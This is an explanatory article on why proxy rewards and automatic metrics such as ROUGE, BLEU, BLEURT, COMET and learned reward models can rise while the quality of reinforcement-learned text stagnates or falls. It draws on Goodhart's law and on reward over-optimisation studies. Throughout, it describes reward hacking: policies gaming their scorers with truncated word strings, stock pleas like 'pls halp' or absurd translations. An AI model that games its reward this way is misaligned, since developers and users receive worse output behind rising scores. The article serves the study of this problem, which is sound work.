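# Why automatic metrics and reward scores may fail to show whether reinforcement-learned text is any good

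## How a text generator is trained on a score

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Developers first train the model to continue text that people wrote. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces texts, each text receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring texts more probable. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT were trained this way, and researchers have also applied the method to summaries, translations and stories.

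Nobody can compute the quality of a text directly, so training uses a substitute score, usually called a proxy reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some familiar proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and passing unit tests for working code. When training works as intended, the average proxy reward rises, but this does not show whether the texts have improved.

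### One training step

One example is a model that summarises posts from the forum site Reddit. The prompt, x, is a post from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) in which a young man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. The model in training, called the policy, is a probability distribution over texts, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. Suppose it draws four summaries and a scorer returns one number for each: 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.9. The average is 0.1, so two summaries are above average, by 1.1 and 0.3, and two are below, by 0.4 and 1.0.

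For each summary y, the algorithm now shifts the policy's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that fix its probabilities) in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to text y after prompt x, ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable, and A is the summary's score minus the average score. The update makes the summary more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers many of these "policy gradient" algorithms, which differ mainly in how they estimate A and in how far they let a single step move the model. Training repeats this step many thousands of times with new prompts and new samples.

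The score applies to the whole text. If the best of the four summaries is crisp but contains an invented detail, the update makes both the crisp writing and the invented detail more probable, because the number 1.2 doesn't distinguish between them.

### Where the score comes from

The score can come from a formula. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person, and BLEU makes a similar comparison for translations. Automatic metrics like these take very little computation, but they require a reference text.

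People could score the texts instead, but training needs more scores than they can provide. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) typically generated two million texts in a training run, but had only about 60,000 human judgements for each summarisation task. They therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and used it to score the texts.

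The standard recipe starts by showing a person two texts for the same prompt and asking which is better. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that gives out a single number, r(x,y), for prompt x and text y. Training adjusts it to reduce this loss over all the recorded comparisons:

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that the chance of a rater picking one text over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the reward model scores the preferred text 2 points higher, it in effect gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred text scores 2 points lower, the loss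 is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

The newest source is the LLM judge, a language model that receives instructions on how to grade a text or how to choose between two, sometimes with a rubric of weighted criteria for the prompt at hand. Developers use such judges both to train models and to test them. (For mathematics and program code, a checker can often verify the answer outright. Most prose allows no such check.)

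Whatever the source, training on the score alone tends to ruin the text. Ziegler and colleagues point out that maximising a score for positive sentiment, with nothing to hold the model back, would lead to incoherent writing. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

R is the reward that the algorithm raises, and r is the score from the metric, reward model or judge. As before, π(y|x) is the policy's probability for the text. π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same text. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The developers choose β, a positive number, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Suppose training has made a text 150 times more likely. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so with β at 0.1 the text loses half a point of reward. The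 average of this log ratio over the policy's own texts is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its texts close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues' raters judged only the style of a story's continuation, so the penalty also had to keep the continuation coherent and on topic. Training only approximates the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which is the reference model's distribution reweighted towards high scores.

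### What one number cannot hold

People want a text to be correct, readable and useful, and to stick to what the prompt asked for. Stiennon and colleagues could not tell from a single preference how their summaries had improved, so they asked labellers to rate coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately, each on a seven-point scale. The models trained with reinforcement learning beat those trained without it on all four ratings, most clearly on coverage.

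The generated texts should also vary, but variety is hard to score because it is a property of a collection of texts, not of a single text. A story generator that answered every request with the same excellent story could earn the highest score each time. The penalty discourages this only indirectly, and *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) lists reduced diversity of output among the known problems of models trained this way.

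A single number has to combine all these qualities. An accurate but clumsy summary and a fluent one containing a false statement may both score 0.8, and training on that score then favours neither. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as compression, in which many different texts receive the same score. These include a valid proof and a fabricated one if the scorer is flawed enough.

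### A chain of substitutions

Training with a reward model can go wrong at any of three points, even if the other two go well. Raters may approve text that the developers don't want, the reward model may wrongly predict what raters will approve, and the policy may not learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

Raters may approve of the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on the choices of paid labellers, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suggest this may be because some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy.

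The reward model may wrongly predict which text raters prefer. Lambert and Calandra put its accuracy on new comparisons at 60 to 75 per cent at best in typical practice. Some of the remaining disagreement is noise, since raters also disagree with each other, but some is systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary. When these edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the study's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. Training a policy on that model therefore creates an incentive for longer summaries that no rater intended.

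The policy may also score well in a way that nobody foresaw. Lambert mentions rare tokens that raise the score through some accident of the reward model's training, so the policy can score higher by repeating them. Reinforcement learning can weaken abilities that the training data never exercise, and the score on those data won't show the loss.

An automatic metric replaces both the human raters and the reward model trained to imitate them with a measure of how closely the text resembles a reference. With an LLM judge, the model's rating replaces the raters' approval. In both cases, the score may still not reflect what the developers wanted.

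Lambert and Calandra call the general problem objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model, train the policy and evaluate the result as three numerically separate steps, with no mathematical guarantee that success in one carries over to the next. In their account, taking a rising reward as proof of a better model assumes a correlation that nobody has proved. Repeating the human ratings at the end helps with part of this. If the same pool of labellers judges the finished model, a good result shows that the reward model and the policy fitted those labellers, but not that the labellers were right. Ziegler and colleagues called relying on such a test "perilous" and printed samples for readers to judge.

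### Ranking with a score and aiming at it

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described what happened when central banks began using monetary statistics to guide policy. The relationship between the chosen statistic and inflation had looked dependable. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that in most cases it broke down once the statistic became a target. Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the idea and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Strathern's version is the familiar one: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

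A score can be used to rank texts whose writers weren't trying to raise it, or to train a policy to raise it. Among texts of the first kind, long and detailed summaries may well be better on average, so a score that depends partly on length will rank them tolerably well. But a policy trained on that score gets a higher reward for longer summaries whether or not they contain more detail.

A score that agrees with human judgement on one set of texts may therefore not agree with it on another. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their labellers' choices about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from models without reinforcement learning, but only about 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. They had not trained that model on ROUGE, so the drop came from the change in the texts and not from the model learning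 to exploit ROUGE. When a model is trained on the score itself, the texts also change, and training favours those that the score wrongly rates highly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalise the argument with a simple mathematical model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. A text's score M is its true quality G plus an error ξ. M and G may correlate strongly across all texts, but some top scorers are good while others have large errors, and the mixture depends on how often extreme errors occur. Where very large errors are common enough, their rough rule implies that a score with a correlation of 0.9 can safely pick out the top 49 per cent of candidates, but no smaller share. Safely picking the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995. Reinforcement learning can be far more selective than that, because it makes the generator frequently produce texts that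 were once extremely rare.

Testing on new prompts does not expose the problem because, as Lambert explains, the policy really has become better at earning the score and will keep earning it on prompts it was not trained on. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so testing it on new examples reveals the overfitting.

### What a rising reward curve is compatible with

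A reward curve plots the proxy score, M. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) observe that when a proxy rises, what it stands for can improve, stagnate or decline. The same small model produces all three, depending on the errors.

The text may be getting better. If quality and error are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and quality has three times the variance of the error, then each extra point of score brings three quarters of a point of quality on average, however high the score goes. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because quality keeps rising even as the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers fades towards zero. Real training runs can go well too. Stiennon and colleagues trained a fairly small model with reinforcement learning, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61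 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times its size without the reinforcement learning.

Text with a higher score may be no better. Suppose a text's score is its quality plus an error, where quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. If only texts scoring above a threshold are kept, then once the threshold is above 1, raising it further removes good and bad texts in equal proportion. The average quality of the remaining texts is therefore 0.66 whether the threshold is 2 or 20.

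The text may instead get worse as its score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case where extreme scoring errors are common and fall mostly on low-quality texts. In that case, average quality approaches its minimum as the score increases. Stiennon and colleagues saw something similar when they optimised much harder against an early reward model, and its scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

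Lambert regards over-optimisation, the point past which more reward means worse text, as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. Ulurmak and Kurban treat divergence as something to measure case by case. The bell-curve case supports their view, since quality never falls in it, but nobody training a policy knows the distribution of the errors in advance. Reward rises in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a measure of quality that is independent of the score.

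## When the reward is an automatic metric such as ROUGE or BLEU

In the mid-2010s, researchers trained neural summarisers and translators to predict the next word of human-written texts, then used a metric such as ROUGE or BLEU to compare the finished systems. Reinforcement learning let them train on the metric itself. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces today's reward models to this work. ROUGE and BLEU are simple formulas, so we can work out by hand how a bad text can get a high score.

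### What the metrics compute

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a generated summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the generated summary, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference. The usual score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (c + r)

Here m is the number of shared words, c is the length of the generated summary and r is the length of the reference. A word that occurs twice in the reference can match at most twice.

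If the reference is "the council approved the new budget on monday", the broken summary "the council approved the budget on the new" scores 0.875 on precision, recall and F1, because seven of its eight words match and only the third "the" does not. A sound summary, "councillors passed the new spending plan on monday", scores 0.5 because it shares only "the", "new", "on" and "monday" with the reference.

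Two common variants partly account for word order. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words that appear in both texts, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. The broken summary still scores higher on both variants, with 0.71 against 0.29 on ROUGE-2 and 0.75 against 0.5 on ROUGE-L.

BLEU, the traditional metric for translation, is based on precision. It takes the share of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, combines the four shares by multiplication, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. Its designers meant it to score a whole test set, and it works poorly on single sentences. The good summary above has no three-word sequence in common with its reference, so its BLEU score is zero.

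Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, describe two long-known weaknesses of BLEU. Rearranging the phrases of a translation may hardly change the score. And where the wording differs from the reference, BLEU cannot distinguish a harmless synonym from a serious mistake, so replacing "approved" with "passed" lowers the score as much as replacing it with "rejected".

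Learned metrics are meant to fix this. BLEURT is a neural network that takes a translation and a reference and predicts how people would rate the translation. It is based on the language model BERT, trained first on artificial examples to predict several existing scores, including BLEU, and then on human ratings from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. COMET and MetricX are later learned metrics for translation, and both have versions that work without a reference.

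### Summarisers trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, gave an early and unusually clear demonstration of what can go wrong. They first trained a summariser with ordinary next-word prediction on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, then continued with reinforcement learning. For each article, the model produced one summary by random sampling and another by taking the most likely word at every step. The update made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower one.

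They also trained a version on a mixture of the two losses:

L_mixed = γ L_RL + (1 − γ) L_ML

L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, L_ML is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and γ sets the balance between them. γ also has to correct for the two losses' very different magnitudes, so a value of 0.9984 does not necessarily mean that training is almost pure reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 test articles without knowing which model had produced each one. Five workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

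| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. The summaries were also less relevant, although overlap with a reference is supposed to reflect relevance. The most common fault was a string of short, truncated sentences at the end. One summary of a motor-racing report ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the summary from the model without reinforcement learning scored 41.6.

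The F1 formula suggests why such endings can raise the score. Suppose a summary of c words has m matches with a reference of r words, and the model adds one more word, which has a probability p of matching. The expected score becomes 2(m + p) / (c + r + 1), which is an increase if p is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.4, any word with more than a one-in-five chance of matching raises the expected score, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. Words like "in" and "and" may well meet that threshold. The same reasoning holds roughly for ROUGE-L, except that the extra word must also match in the right order. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

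Adding the language-modelling loss fixed the endings, because that loss is high for improbable sequences such as a lone "And." The mixed model scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 but received the best ratings for both readability and relevance. However, its summary of the same racing report contains the false claim that the driver Jenson Button was someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", and neither rating scale measured accuracy.

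### Why a good ranking of systems is not enough

Researchers had reason to trust ROUGE because its scores, averaged over many documents, had ranked summarisation systems in much the same order as people did. Reinforcement learning instead uses ROUGE scores to compare different summaries of the same article. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested how well the scores work for this.

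The study used an existing collection of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had five summaries, one by a person and four by models, and five crowd workers had rated each summary. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the ratings was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L were slightly lower, and those for versions of BLEU ranged from 0.26 to 0.32. The researchers also counted a summary as good if it was among the top two for its article and had an average rating of at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 39 per cent of the summaries that were good according to ROUGE-1 met this standard.

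A reward model trained on the same kind of ratings reached a correlation of 0.505 with the ratings of summaries it had not been trained on, without needing a reference summary. Böhm and colleagues then trained one summariser on ROUGE and another on this learned reward, and asked three people to rate the results for 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The ROUGE-trained summariser had a higher ROUGE-1 score (40.9 against 39.2) but a lower human rating (1.75 against 2.20). The summariser trained on the learned reward was rated higher for 75 per cent of the articles, and the ROUGE-trained one for 15 per cent. Twenty articles is a small sample, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

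In a second comparison, five people rated three systems that build summaries by copying sentences. The systems' ROUGE-1 scores were 41.5, 40.0 and 39.6, but their human ratings were in the reverse order, at 1.66, 2.27 and 2.52. The two systems with the higher ROUGE scores had been trained with ROUGE as the reward. The system with the highest score also produced the longest summaries, and in that range of lengths longer summaries tend to score higher on ROUGE. So once developers had trained on ROUGE, it failed here even at ranking whole systems, which it was supposed to do well.

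Part of the problem is that the reference summaries can be poor. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, with average ratings of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. Length explains much of the gap, but the opening sentences would still have scored about 5.68 if adjusted to the length of the references. In the 20 cases where the labellers had most strongly favoured the opening sentences, the researchers found that 13 references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline. A summariser trained on ROUGE is rewarded for matching these references, including their defects.

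### ROUGE against a learned reward

The main experiment by Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 Reddit posts instead, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on those summaries. They then collected human comparisons, trained a reward model on them and used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning. They also collected comparisons on the new policy's summaries and trained again. The public dataset has almost 65,000 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had found that their labellers rewarded copying, so to avoid this problem the researchers trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of a sample of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). The researchers judged a policy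 mainly by how often labellers preferred its summaries to those the posters had written.

This design allowed a direct comparison between ROUGE and a learned reward. On summaries from the policy trained on human feedback, ROUGE matched the labellers' choices no more often than chance, while the reward model matched them 62 per cent of the time. The reward model's result shows that ROUGE did not fail because the summaries were too alike to rank.

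The researchers also tested ROUGE as a target without any training. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-n, and a larger n selects more strongly for the score. As n grew, the labellers' preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked early, at a much lower level than for those chosen by a reward model, and then declined. The reinforcement-learning algorithm can't have caused this decline, because the model was never updated.

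### Translation: BLEU can rise without a gain and fall without a loss

Google's translation team had run into a milder form of the problem a few years earlier. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a system that the team trained first to predict the next word and then to maximise a reward. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the team used a similar metric called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts all matching sequences of one to four words, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two. (On the council example, it gives the broken sentence 0.58 and the sound one 0.23.) Like Paulus and colleagues, the team combined the reward with some of the ordinary language-modelling loss.

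For English to French, the reward training raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, a record at the time. Human raters scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The models' translations averaged 4.46 before the training and 4.44 after it, while human translations averaged 4.82.

The team offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may have been too few, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what raters perceive as quality. In the same table, the older phrase-based system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a human rating of 3.87, so moving from it to the neural system had added about 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, which is only a rough guide, another 0.81 BLEU points should have raised the rating by about 0.14. No such increase appeared, although a test of this size might have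 missed it. The team therefore left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on Google's production data.

Training on ROUGE alone made the summaries worse, but here the metric went up and the translations stayed about as good as before.

By 2021 learned metrics were available, and Shu and colleagues asked whether BLEURT would make a better reward for translation in four language pairs. Their method is a simpler relative of the policy-gradient update. The model produced ten candidate translations of each source sentence, and BLEURT scored them. Training then pushed the model's own score for the best candidate above its score for the worst by a set margin.

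| Translation into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

The Japanese result would have looked very bad to anyone who tracked only BLEU, which fell by more than a quarter. The wording had changed by about 12 tokens per sentence, in sentences that averaged about 26 words.

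For each language except Romanian, crowd workers compared translations of 50 sentences from before and after training. Over the three languages together, the BLEURT-trained model won on coverage (how much of the meaning survives) in 23 per cent of cases and lost in 17 per cent, and most of the rest were ties. That is roughly 35 wins and 25 losses, a split that chance could easily produce, though Shu and colleagues read it as a clear sign of better coverage. The two models did equally well on fluency and almost equally well on adequacy (how relevant the meaning is to the original). On Japanese alone, the trained model won on coverage in 22 per cent of cases and lost in 20 per cent, and the raters slightly favoured the old model on adequacy.

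It is safer to conclude only that BLEU fell by eight points and the raters noticed no clear loss. Together with Google's result, this shows that neither a fall nor a rise in a metric proves that the quality of the text changed in the same direction. However, the raters did not have to know the source language, so they mostly judged each translation by comparing it with the English reference. BLEURT also scores a translation against the reference, so the raters and the reward could miss some of the same errors.

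The researchers also read 40 translations where BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had dropped, and judged 25 to be better, 10 about the same and 5 worse. But they also found that changing only a player's surname in a sentence about a basketball coach could shift the BLEURT score considerably.

### Learned metrics as targets

These results made learned metrics seem like the solution, and developers of translation systems now use them to choose training data, to pick the best of several candidate translations, and as rewards. *RIVAL* (2025) lists recent translation models trained by reinforcement learning, including MT-R1-Zero, whose reward combines fixed rules with a metric.

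However, learned metrics have their own errors, which training can exploit. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) found that models optimised for BLEURT can produce absurd translations that receive high scores, as Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents various cases in which MetricX misjudges a translation, and finds that these "holes" lead to reward hacking when MetricX supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Unlike a high ROUGE score, a high score from a neural metric does not guarantee that the text shares any words with a reference, and nobody can work out the metric's mistakes from a formula.

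Pombal and colleagues studied how evaluation is affected when developers tune a system with one metric and then test it with the same or a similar metric. They call this metric interference. Their main experiment used a metric during decoding, when a trained model chooses its output. The model produced 20 candidate translations. The program scored each one with COMET, using the other candidates as references, and kept the one with the highest average score.

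This raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38 for English to Chinese. By an earlier rule of thumb, a gain of that size should mean people would prefer the new system more than 90 per cent of the time. But BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21, and BLEURT fell slightly. When the researchers chose translations by BLEURT instead, BLEURT rose and COMET fell slightly. In each case, the translations looked best on the metric used to choose them.

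Human judgements show that the distortion matters. Automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET in this way first in all 11 language pairs at WMT's 2024 competition, but human judges did not. The metrics exaggerated a gain that was probably real, since earlier human evaluations had found that choosing candidates by a quality metric improves translations.

Testing on a different metric from the one used for tuning may not solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric reproduced the human ranking of that COMET-tuned system against its competitors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and XCOMET, a relative of COMET, 0.820, so switching to another learned metric gained nothing. Developers train these metrics on similar data with similar architectures, and their errors tend to coincide. The metric chrF, which is based on overlapping characters,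 has little in common with COMET but scored only 0.596. Independence from the reward doesn't help if a metric measures quality poorly. The researchers' own correction, which uses other metrics to estimate what COMET would have given without interference, also scored 0.828 and did slightly better than COMET among the strongest systems.

Their experiments covered data selection and decoding, not reinforcement learning. They expect interference to be weaker when a metric only shapes a model's training than when it is used to pick the output directly. That may hold for data selection, where nearly all the metrics in their tests showed a gain from the filtered data. Their expectation is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, because a long training run can make absurd translations common, whereas choosing among 20 ordinary translations can only yield an ordinary one.

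Metrics also become less reliable as translation systems improve. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that metrics correlate poorly with human judgement when they compare translations of the same source, and even more poorly when those translations are good. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that the standard WMT test for choosing between metrics favours those that weight adequacy over fluency. On that test, a version of CometKiwi that favours adequacy beat a more balanced version of MetricX, but MetricX won when the researchers corrected the test's imbalance. Developers who choose the metric that wins the standard test as their reward also adopt its bias towards adequacy.

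In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the WMT organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked that year's entries using automatic metrics. They warned that this ranking might favour systems that had used metrics to choose their output, and said that a ranking based on human evaluation would replace it.

### What metrics and reward models share

COMET, BLEURT and the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues are all neural networks trained on human judgements to give a text a numerical score. Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models both score the quality of generated text and suffer from the same weaknesses. They can still differ in design, training, testing and use. Gehrmann sees the key difference as one of scope, since metrics tend to be specialised, while reward models tend to assess broad abilities across many tasks. Developers already borrow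 from each to build the other. For example, ReMedy, a 2025 translation metric that *RIVAL* describes, is built as a reward model trained on pairwise preferences.

The two research communities nevertheless work mostly apart. In Gehrmann's analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10 per cent of citations went from one field to the other. Two small experiments suggest that this separation does harm. The first used the hard part of a benchmark for reward models, where the task was to pick which of two translations people had rated higher. CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, was right 86 per cent of the time for English to Chinese, against 80 per cent for the much larger GPT-4o. It also beat GPT-4o for English to German, but lost clearly on translations into English. The second experiment tested how well a metric and several prompted language models could judge whether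 a summary's content can be traced to its source article. The metric, which was trained for that purpose, had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements. The best of the language models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.50.

If metrics and reward models are this closely related, the results of using ROUGE, BLEU and BLEURT as rewards are evidence about reward models in general. Gehrmann expects both metrics and reward models to approximate human preference on typical texts and diverge from it on rare ones, and thinks a reward model that nobody can exploit is probably impossible. The paper therefore recommends that the two fields share methods but stay separate, because a score used for training cannot also serve as the check on the result.

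Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE, but not with the metrics of meaning that, according to Gehrmann's history, already existed in 2020. Their result shows that a model of human preference works better than counting overlapping words, but it leaves open how much of that advantage a good learned metric would have matched.

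## When the reward is a learned model of human preference: over-optimisation

A reward model trained on human comparisons is a better target than ROUGE, but it can also be over-optimised. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different penalty for drifting from the reference model. A weaker penalty allowed stronger optimisation. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit users.

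Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers approved of the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their approval fell as the reward rose.

The researchers published eight summaries from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from its starting point. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and end in a plea such as "pls halp", whether the post is about a broken fridge or a secretive girlfriend. The summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

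Tests on a later reward model of the same size suggest that the plea appeared because it raised the reward score. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, adding "What should I do?" to a reference summary raised its score about 66 per cent of the time. With a larger reward model, it did so about 25 per cent of the time.

### A larger model in place of the labellers

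Each point on a curve like this needs many human judgements because neighbouring policies differ only slightly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted enough points to fit formulas, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward.

A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 simulated comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

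They measured optimisation by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the KL divergence. Rank all the answers the initial policy could give by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n·u^(n−1), so an answer at the very top becomes n times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers:

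KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites a later proof that the formula is in general only an upper bound. KL grows slowly with n, from 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples to 10 at 60,000.

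### Two formulas for the rise and fall

In these experiments the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold reward under best-of-n and another fitted it under reinforcement learning:

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. (This β is not the penalty coefficient from the earlier sections.) Roughly, α describes how fast R rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it.

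For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope is zero, with a height of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak, and beyond that the answers are worse than the initial policy's.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is three times β, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The whole gain is lost at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.7 times the distance of the peak, so the decline is more gradual than with best-of-n.

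With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these values:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 samples. In the real experiments, the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, although a straight line did not fit it well. At that rate, the proxy score would rise by 58 per cent between n = 148 and n = 60,000, while the gold reward fell by a third.

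The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the start, where the researchers say it probably doesn't hold.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and more to over-optimise. KL therefore can't show which of two methods has optimised harder. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Stiennon and colleagues had also noticed that, at equal average reward, human labellers rated summaries from the two methods about equally, although the reinforcement-learned policy had moved further from its starting point.

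### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies did better. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, which moved the peak further out and made it higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so almost all the benefit came from the fall in β.

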